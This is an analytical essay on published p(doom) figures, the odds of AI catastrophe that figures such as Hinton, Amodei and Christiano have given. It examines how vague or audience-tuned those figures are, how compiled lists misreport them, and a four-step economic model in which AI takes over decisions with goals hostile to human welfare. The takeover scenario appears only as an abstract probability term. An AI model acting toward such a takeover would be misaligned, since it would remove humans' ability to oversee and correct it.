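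PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, quotes Hinton in its *List of p(doom) values* as saying "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, after an earlier p(doom) of 10%. Taken as percentages, the two answers would mean that his estimate of the chance of a bad outcome had risen fivefold. But if he meant that nobody can tell how things will turn out, his estimate may not have risen at all. The questions also differ, because a future that isn't good could still be far from a catastrophe.

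Hinton also used the phrase in June 2024, when he gave a "50-50 chance" that AI outsmarts humanity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). The same month he told METR that, on his own reasoning, the existential threat was above 50%. If both figures were literal and had the same deadline, he thought AI more likely to threaten our existence than to outsmart us, which would be odd because the AI he fears is smarter than people. The two statements are consistent if he meant "fifty-fifty" loosely.

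The habit of saying "50%" to mean "I don't know" is most common among people with little education or skill with numbers. Hinton has both, but he says that nobody has the information needed to estimate this risk, and skill with numbers can't make up for that. Paul Christiano's "coin flip" looks more like a real estimate of 50%, because he attached a condition to it and had given about the same figure for a similar condition in 2023. An interviewer could settle the matter by asking whether the speaker means 50% or doesn't know.

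People asked for odds also show a milder pull towards even odds. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, chosen so that the true figure had only a 10% chance of lying beyond them. A second group saw the typical values and gave odds. To match the first group, they would have had to say 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1, or a 25% chance. The first group was overconfident, since the true figure lay beyond its values 24% of the time. The second group gave estimates that were too high, averaging 34% for outcomes that occurred 26% of the time. Interviewers ask about p(doom) in the second way, by naming an outcome and asking for its odds.

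### What a "wild guess" is good for

Hinton has called his own number a wild guess. Speakers who add such a disclaimer tell listeners how much weight to put on the number. In the survey by Bruine de Bruin and Carman, the answers that people explained as "don't know" were worse than the ones they called good estimates, in that they were less closely related to people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

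Suppose a listener puts the risk at 2% and hears an expert say 10%. If she trusts the expert's estimate as much as her own, she might move to the midpoint, 6%. If he calls it a wild guess and she gives it a tenth of the total weight, she moves to 2.8%.

A wild guess can be too low as well as too high. If a speaker who says 10% could just as easily have said 2% or 30%, his average answer is 14%, and someone who had to act today on his opinion alone should prepare for a risk of about that size. His disclaimer that the number is a guess matters far more when comparing two of his statements, since a change from 10% to 20% between interviews would be well within that range.

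In the Financial Times in September 2026, Tim Harford asked whether exchanging p(doom) estimates was a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. He pointed out that people make forecasts as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. He described a project that uses AI systems to forecast both huge AI disasters and smaller ones, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Forecasters can check the predictions about smaller disasters against events. For AI killing around a billion people, the systems' estimates were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

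### Fitting the message to the listener

An audience can influence a speaker who doesn't intend to mislead anyone. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the design of the classic experiment by Higgins and Rholes (1978). Participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could seem either good or bad. They then described him to a listener, who supposedly had to identify him. The experimenters told some participants that the listener liked the man and others that the listener disliked him.

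Participants described the man in the essay more favourably to a listener who liked him. When they tried to recall the essay, even two weeks later, they remembered it with the same slant. Those who knew the listener's attitude but never wrote a description showed no such bias.

If this carries over to AI, a company head who spends a month reassuring investors might come to remember the evidence as more reassuring than it was. He would then give the same low number in private and believe it, so comparing his public and private statements would not reveal that his audiences had changed his mind. But participants in the experiments described a stranger they had read about in an essay, and an executive knows far more about AI than they knew about him.

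The speaker's trust in the audience also matters. In their experiments, Echterhoff and colleagues found the memory bias when people spoke to a member of their own group, but not when they spoke to an outsider. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* likewise found that people adapted to a group with a shared view only if they trusted the group. An AI researcher may therefore adapt more to worried colleagues over lunch than to a senator, so what she says in private isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

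### A forecaster with a reputation to protect

Forecasters may also change their numbers deliberately. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse professional forecasters who want to look well informed. In an invented example of this incentive, everyone expects 2% inflation next year. One forecaster's private research points to 6%, and she trusts it as much as the general view, so her honest forecast is 4%.

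The forecaster's clients can't see her research, but they will eventually see the inflation rate. The closer it is to what they think her research pointed to, the more talented they will think she is. She expects inflation to be about 4%. If she says 4% and they assume she is honest, they will work out that her research pointed to 6%, which would look poor if inflation turned out as she expects. She would rather they thought it had pointed to 4%. An honest forecaster with that research would have said 3%, so she says 3%, halfway between her real belief and the 2% everybody already expected.

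This works only while the clients assume she is honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that once clients understand her incentive, forecasts in equilibrium are no longer biased towards the general view, but they become imprecise. She would be tempted to adjust an exact number, so she can credibly give only a rough one. Sam Altman's "big enough to take seriously" and Demis Hassabis's "above zero" are imprecise, although caution would also explain the wording.

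The model doesn't fit extinction well, because nobody would be left to admire the forecasters who predicted it. People can grade these forecasts only if humanity survives, and then the lowest number will look best. But listeners immediately judge a speaker by whether she sounds sensible. That could lead her to lower her number for the public and raise it for safety researchers.

Competition has the opposite effect. In the working paper behind the article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) show that forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another when only the best forecast wins a prize. A commentator competing for attention is in a similar position, since one more guest who says 10% is barely newsworthy.

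Laboratory experiments give the reputation model some support. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found in *Looking into Crystal Balls* that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the model predicts, but some of the participants' behaviour didn't fit the model. The finding on uncertainty suggests that forecasters should have less reason to shade their odds of AI catastrophe than their odds of something nearly everyone thinks they can foresee.

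### Whether insiders exaggerate the danger

Critics accuse AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem powerful. According to Axios, they also say Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would benefit them as the dominant companies. The Los Angeles Times also reported a suspicion that the leaders want rules that make it harder for new competitors to emerge.

People with nothing to sell give similar odds, which is the best reply to the claim that the warnings are marketing. Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed don't work for AI companies, and they answered anonymously, yet their mean estimate was about 16%. Shane Legg gave 5 to 50% in 2011, when DeepMind had no product to advertise. The warnings have also attracted proposals for regulation that no company would want, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal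 regulator sets safety rules.

Coxon's resignation is further evidence against the accusation. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he publicly accused it of acting irresponsibly, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to raise their price.

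These replies are good evidence that insiders mean what they say, but a company may still give its sincerely worried employees more freedom to speak when their warnings serve its interests.

### Whether insiders hold back

In his post of 8 September 2026, Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and accused many executives and senior researchers of voicing more fear in private than in the press. If he is right, the odds they give in public are lower than the odds they believe.

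Two of his former colleagues partly supported him. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though Fortune (2026) noted that he was speaking for himself, not the company. Marks's claim is worrying if true, because senior employees usually know the most about unreleased models. But they also tend to own the most shares, so critics could cite the same pattern as evidence of hype.

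The best reply to Coxon is that someone can believe the odds are 10%, tell a reporter 10%, and still sound terrified when talking to a friend. Amodei has publicly given odds as high as 25%, so he at least has hardly tried to sound reassuring. If people adapt most to listeners they trust, Coxon's colleagues may have expressed some of the fear he heard because they were matching his own.

Coxon's testimony can't settle the matter, because he gave no names, no private numbers and no dated example of someone telling a journalist one thing and him another. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no proof or specific examples. Coxon may also have spent most of his time with the most worried people, or remembered their frightening remarks best.

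Someone was also likely to make such a claim eventually, whether or not it was true, because these companies employ thousands of people. Suppose there is a 90% chance that at least one employee would publicly accuse executives of hiding their fear if they were hiding it, and a 60% chance if they weren't. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that executives were hiding their fear should then raise that estimate only to 60%. Benton's and Marks's support adds less than it would have if they had spoken first, because they work at the same company and were responding to his post.

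The post's popularity is not evidence for its claims. Lichtenberg compares its more than 100 million views with the 6.1 million for the announcement of Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024. He cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep encountering it.

### The missing comparison

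To identify an audience effect, someone would have to ask a speaker the same question in the same month before two different audiences. The public record of prominent figures contains no such pair of answers, though four pairs come close.

| Speaker and month | First audience | Second audience | Why they don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, June 2024 | METR: above 50%, or 10–20% after weighing others' views | Canadian television: "50-50" | An existential threat; AI outsmarting humanity |
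| Hinton, September 2026 | BBC: 10% | NDTV: 10–20% | Extinction within ten years; catastrophic harm with no deadline |
| Hinton, October 2026 | The Guardian: 10–20% | Reporters in Vienna: 10–20% | A deadline of "coming decades" for the first only |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Toronto lectures: "high risk" | Podcast: "more like" 10% than 1% | Three years; one year |

The October pair is the closest. Hinton gave the same number both times, assuming the Guardian figure was his current estimate, as DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* presents it. But he had little reason to give British and Austrian journalists different odds.

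Testing Coxon's claim would require private statements, and none of the four includes one. A researcher could ask executives to answer the same written question, with a fixed event and deadline, twice in a month, once for publication and once anonymously. The anonymous numbers should be higher if Coxon's claim is right and lower if the hype accusation is right. One executive's answers would prove little, because they might vary from day to day, as Christiano's do. But five executives would all give higher numbers anonymously by chance only about one time in 32.

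## What compiled p(doom) lists can show

Many people never see the interviews, only compiled lists that give each person one line and usually one percentage. Journalists, campaigners and economists use these lists too, so a compiler's small choices can carry over into their work.

### Who compiles the lists

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) listed 39 people in a table on 29 November 2026. Volunteers maintain the table to illustrate the term. Its columns gave each person's number, a date, a one-line biography and a reference, but not the event, deadline or conditions that the number refers to. Nine entries had no date. Editors had added footnotes explaining 13 of the entries, but only three footnotes gave a calendar deadline for the catastrophe: 2100 for a software engineer known as 15, the next decade for Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and the next 100 years for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

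PauseAI's list ends with an invitation to join its campaign. PauseAI defines p(doom) broadly enough to include social collapse after a cyber attack, and warns that many speakers never specify a time horizon. The list ranks 22 named people roughly from most to least alarmed, alongside some survey averages and the odds of dying in other ways. One pull in Russian roulette (17%) comes just below Dario Amodei. Ten pulls come between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, which is about right for an 84% chance of dying if the player spins the cylinder each time. These comparisons make the percentages vivid, but they may influence what readers consider a normal answer, as example odds did for the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's test.

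Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, compiled the third list to make people less dependent on a few numbers. In April 2020, he noted in *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) that people worried about human extinction kept citing one informal survey from 2008, which apparently had only 13 participants. He collected every estimate he could find, for AI and other dangers, hoping that the anchoring effects of many different estimates would partly cancel out. He also offered a blank spreadsheet so that readers could write down their own odds before seeing anyone else's.

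Aird drew many of his entries from *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), a review by SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox that recorded the method and evidence behind each estimate and judged their quality. The review found that researchers often cited poorly made estimates even when better ones existed. *Key concepts*, a guide to both databases from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, tells users not to repeat the estimates as facts and not to combine them without checking how they interact.

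### Checking Wikipedia's table

Several entries don't match their own references or footnotes.

| Person | Entry | What the person said |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | About 5–50%, May 2025 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", in May 2011 |
| Toby Ord | 10%, October 2023 | About 10%, in a book from 2020 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25%, September 2025 | 25% in September 2025; 10–25% in 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90%, August 2022 | Nobody should be confident of odds below 10% or above 90% |
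| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01%, April 2024 | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
| Paul Christiano | 50%, May 2023 | 46% for an irreversibly ruined future; 20% for most people dying |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9–99.999999%, no date | Two separate figures from 2024 |

The date beside Legg's name is the day an editor looked up the page. The same is true of the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 0% comes from a magazine article published three months before his listed date. The gap hardly matters for Andreessen, but Legg's answer is fourteen years older than its listed date. Sorting the table by date would place it after GPT-4, although he gave it before neural networks had transformed the field.

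Amodei's entry combines a range from one occasion with a date from another. Its reference is an Axios article with 25% in the headline. He did give both the range and the single figure, so the entry isn't far wrong, but it doesn't show that the single figure came two years later.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was discussing what would happen if somebody developed transformative AI very soon. He had little sympathy for anyone who thought a takeover in that case was less than 10% or more than 90% likely. He wasn't giving his own odds, and someone who believed either 30% or 70% could have written this.

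Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is also listed at 10–90% in the table, but his range is an estimate. In 2023 an interviewer said his own guess was "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent," and Leike answered, "That's probably the range I would give too." The table therefore uses the same figure for a rule about overconfidence and for a very uncertain forecast.

LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid strike, and somebody converted his comparison into a percentage. The table's upper limit for him, 1 in 10,000, is 66 times the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid in any century. That limit would be too high if he meant an asteroid of that size, and could be too low if he meant a smaller one. Readers could instead use his original comparison, which is in the footnote.

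Aird handled a similar case better. A reader of his post suggested adding the physicist Frank Tipler, who had said he thought humans would "be wiped out this century". Aird added the quotation but left the estimate blank, so nobody could average it with the others by mistake. He wasn't confident that Tipler meant a probability above 50%, or even that Tipler meant extinction and not just the end of civilization.

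Christiano's entry gives his 2023 estimate for the broadest event he considered, as rounded up in a newspaper headline. A footnote adds some of his other figures, but it lists about 20% for "human extinction", when his 20% was for more than half of all people dying. The entry also omits his September 2026 estimate of a 15% risk over three years, even though the footnote's link to his 2023 post dates from October 2026.

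Yampolskiy's 99.9% leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while his 99.999999% leaves a 1 in 100 million chance. The second chance is 100,000 times smaller, although the two percentages look almost the same. He posted the longer figure in March 2024 with a link to PauseAI's list, so he was apparently commenting on one list when he gave the number that went into the next. Scribner gives a third figure for him, 99.99%.

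Some entries explain their figures much better. Geoffrey Hinton's gives both of his June 2024 figures, one labelled as his independent impression and the other as his all-things-considered view. The footnote for 15 is one of the most complete statements in the table, specifying extinction caused by AI by 2100 and allowing for people's attempts to prevent it.

### Choosing one number for Hinton

Two compilers can quote the same person accurately but make him sound quite different if each gives only one figure, as happened with Hinton. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, quotes him as putting the existential threat at "more than 50 percent". It notes that this was his personal estimate but leaves out the 10 to 20% he gave in the same answer. Axios' September 2026 explainer gives only the 10 to 20%, from a later interview.

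The people on the book's page are also a selected group. Everyone on it who gave an estimate had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so LeCun couldn't have appeared. Choosing people this way is reasonable for showing that respected scientists are worried, but it wouldn't be a reliable way to estimate how many are.

The choice of figure for Hinton can even change the apparent opinion of the whole group. Wikipedia's table lists 37 people besides Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, whose figures are given only as "above 0%" and are excluded here. If every other open-ended figure is read at its limit, so that "above 80%" becomes 80%, the median for those 37 is 10% using the lower end of each person's range and 30% using the upper end.

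| Change to the entries | Median of lower ends | Median of upper ends |
|---|---|---|
| None; Hinton's range is 10–20% | 10% | 30% |
| Hinton at 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Musk's upper end at 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Altman and Hassabis added at 1% each | 10% | 25% |
| Altman and Hassabis added at 60% each | 10% | 50% |

The upper median is so sensitive because only Elon Musk has an upper end of 30%, and the next six people are all at 50%. Moving Hinton from below the middle to above it shifts the median from 30% to 50%. Musk's 30% is also doubtful, because a Business Insider article cited for him has 20% in its headline, and he said 10 to 20% in Riyadh.

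The lower median barely changes, since eight people are at exactly 10%. But those eight include Karnofsky, who wasn't giving an estimate, and Hubinger, who meant extinction within ten years. Because they were answering different questions, the median isn't an estimate of any one thing, even though it's stable.

### From a list to an economic model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. Their model concerns transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the route to doom into four steps:

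- p1 is the chance that somebody builds transformative AI within a chosen period.
- p2 is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions.
- p3 is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p4 is the chance that its goals start out well but go wrong later, and nobody can correct them.

The last two are alternative ways to reach the same end, so

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

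The economists then invented inputs that roughly reproduce various people's estimates, which they took from PauseAI's list. Five of their nine scenarios are below.

| Estimate to match | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 50% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% |
| Amodei, 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Bengio, 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Musk, 10–20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
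| LeCun, below 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

If Hinton's 50% came from the "Kinda 50-50" remark that PauseAI quotes, a loose remark about good outcomes became a 50% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The figure happens to be close to his independent impression, but if the economists had used the 10 to 20% he usually gives, they would have put him in the same scenario as Musk.

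A compiler turned LeCun's comparison into "below 0.01%", and Growiec and Prettner then describe him as giving "a confident 0%". In the same passage, they include Altman among the company heads who have mentioned estimates of about 10 to 25%, though he appears to have said only that his was above zero. Altman isn't on PauseAI's list.

These slips probably do little to weaken the paper's main conclusion that society should spend heavily on AI safety even if the risk is low. The economists warn readers not to attribute the inputs to the people named, and they decline to predict the true risk. But a reader who looks only at the table of scenarios will find Hinton's name beside 50% in an academic paper, which looks more authoritative than a campaign group's web page.

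Their model also helps explain why a list can't show what someone thinks should happen, since two people with the same estimate could react very differently to the same news. Bengio's and Amodei's scenarios both come to about 20%. If everyone became certain that transformative AI was coming, p1 would be 1 in both. Bengio's result would rise to 38%, while Amodei's would stay at 20% because p1 is already 1 in his scenario.

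Even a sceptic can repeat p(doom) estimates without their details. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", but she prints five estimates that match Wikipedia's and gives no dates or footnotes for them. She also presents Hubinger's forecast for the next decade as a forecast for 2030.

### The case against the numbers

Some critics think that keeping better records of these estimates wouldn't help. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief unless it can justify that belief to them. If a minister acts on a forecast of 10%, for example, somebody has to be able to explain how that figure was reached.

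In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine how a forecaster could justify a probability of AI catastrophe. She could count similar events in the past, but they think the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. She could also use a theory. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, and they use physics to work out how big an impact would be catastrophic. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

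That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another, yet a quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

We trust weather forecasters without following their reasoning because they have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use a record to judge extinction forecasts, even if skill at predicting elections carried over to them. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never says less than 1%. Their forecasts differ only for the rarest events, and only slightly. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better score, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So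 scoring will probably never reveal the error of someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

They also claim that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under one scoring rule, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range.

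These reasons are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a defensible rule for governments, though it doesn't show that the risk is small. A reader of the essay also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk.

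In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King objects to the number mainly as a way of discussing AI risk. He argues that it hides which of several questions people disagree on: whether language models can lead to AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligent, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align. Two people could argue about 5% and 50% for an hour without finding out that they disagree only about the first question. He also notes that campaigners persuaded the public to worry about nuclear war and climate change without centring their arguments on probabilities. To get people used to probabilities, he would rather start with everyday examples, such as a 60% chance of going to a party.

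Some readers thought he was blaming the term for a problem with the subject. One replied that believing AI might kill everyone marks a person as an outsider far more than the term "p(doom)" does. Another warned that people who hear only that AI is risky will answer that every technology is risky, and you will then need probabilities to explain the difference.

Tim Harford argues that even a correct number might not be useful. In a column he republished in October 2026, he describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company couldn't have learned from it that people would want that power in laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10% would still have to find out whether the danger came from engineered viruses, runaway software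 or something else.

Harford also applies two rules from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting: define the outcome so that anyone can check it, then set a deadline and wait. Compilers could require a checkable outcome and record the deadline, but Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is that everyone dies.

### Why an imperfect number may still beat words

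Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defended the use of numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, using words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely". A study of 23 NATO officers found that people interpret such words very differently. Aird similarly defended his database because he thought its estimates were probably better than nothing, or than calling something "plausible".

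Hickman's example supports her case in a way she may not have intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and thinks AI has a 1% chance of helping someone shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, the sceptic would raise that risk estimate to one in a thousand.

Those figures break the martingale rule. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that her estimate will rise to one in a thousand, and this alone adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the average of her possible later estimates. That is ten times her current estimate. To be consistent, she would have to start higher or raise her estimate to no more than one in 10,000 after the attack. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry her much more.

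A p(doom) can be informative even if it is imprecise. A reader of King's post complained that a p(doom) is accurate only to within a factor of ten, so 10% could mean anything from 1% to 100%. Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds, which gives a range from about 1% to about 50%. Even that range is incompatible with both LeCun's view and Yudkowsky's.

Hickman also values being able to follow a forecast over time. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Newspapers were predicting both war and peace in the same weeks, and she argues the combined forecast was easier to use.

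That works because everyone was answering the same question with the same deadline, and the site kept each day's figure. A p(doom) list usually has none of these advantages. Hickman's argument strongly supports asking people for probabilities, but only weakly supports collecting their answers without the questions they were asked.

### What a reader can conclude

A list with good references is reliable evidence that the people on it said what it attributes to them. It also supports the claim that many people who know AI well don't consider the risk negligible. In Wikipedia's table, 24 of the 37 people with usable figures gave estimates with a lower end of at least 10%, or 23 without Karnofsky. They include Amodei, Musk, Hubinger and Leike, who have all worked at leading AI companies. Their statements would still support the claim even if a biased compiler had left out a hundred calmer experts.

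The list also shows vast disagreement, with entries ranging from zero to almost 100%. Different definitions must explain part of this spread, but they can't explain all of it, because Andreessen and Yampolskiy would hardly agree on the odds even if they used the same definition.

The median doesn't establish a consensus, because the people listed aren't a random sample. They are generally well-known people who gave a number and caught a compiler's attention, so someone who tells an interviewer that the question is meaningless is usually left out. The table also weights Hinton's estimate the same as the streamer Destiny's.

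Trends are just as unreliable. Six people in Wikipedia's table have dates in 2023, and the median of the upper ends of their estimates is 35%. For the five with dates in 2026, it is 10%. This difference doesn't show that fear of AI has fallen, because nobody belongs to both groups. Destiny had just raised his estimate, but his 5% still helps lower the 2026 median. Each person generally has one entry, so a new answer replaces the old one and the table doesn't show the change.

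Ranking individuals has the same problem as comparing two interviews, because the figures can cover different periods, outcomes and conditions. The table would rank Vitalik Buterin, at 12%, slightly above Hubinger, at more than 10%, but Hubinger's figure covers only ten years. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, it would reach about 54% by 2100, far above Buterin's overall figure. If nearly all the danger came within the first decade, the two men could be almost equally worried. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving tie at 50%, but Christiano's figure was for an irreversibly ruined future, while Irving's was for extinction if somebody creates superintelligence.

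### What a better record would contain

Some compilers have tried to add context to the estimates. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work. It also marks those who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced AI. Entries copied from Aird's database into *Daily commit*, a software update, include approximate years and a warning that an earlier review may have mistaken an estimate of global catastrophe for one of extinction. Aird invited readers to report any estimate he had misinterpreted.

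Legg's answer from 2011 is a good test of which fields are worth having, since the full question survives.

| Field | Legg's answer |
|---|---|
| Date given | May 2011 |
| Venue | Written questions on LessWrong |
| Position at the time | Co-founder of DeepMind |
| Question | The probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI" |
| Exact words | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Event | Human extinction |
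| Horizon | Within about a year of human-level AI, with no calendar date |
| Conditions | Human-level AI exists; the question also assumes it is "badly done" |
| Whose view | His own; he doesn't say whether he allowed for other people's |
| Who suggested the number | Legg |
| Disclaimer | He didn't think anybody had a good estimate |
| Reasons for the number | None given |
| Compiler's changes | Wikipedia's editors turned two possibilities into a range |

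Wikipedia's "c. 5–50%" omits the conditions on the estimate, which matter most here. The estimate covers a period that begins only when human-level AI arrives. "Badly done" could also mean that the designers were careless, in which case the estimate leaves out the chance that they would be careful.

"Conditions" should also cover what the speaker expects people to do. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, evidently puts his p(doom) at 40%, since the remaining 60%, according to the list, "consists largely of 'we can pause'". The campaign page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Both groups might give the same number, but only the second would have much reason to campaign.

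A better record would also keep every dated answer instead of only the latest. It would need at least a dozen rows for Hinton, and a compiler could group them by the event and deadline each answer refers to before deciding whether any of his odds had changed.
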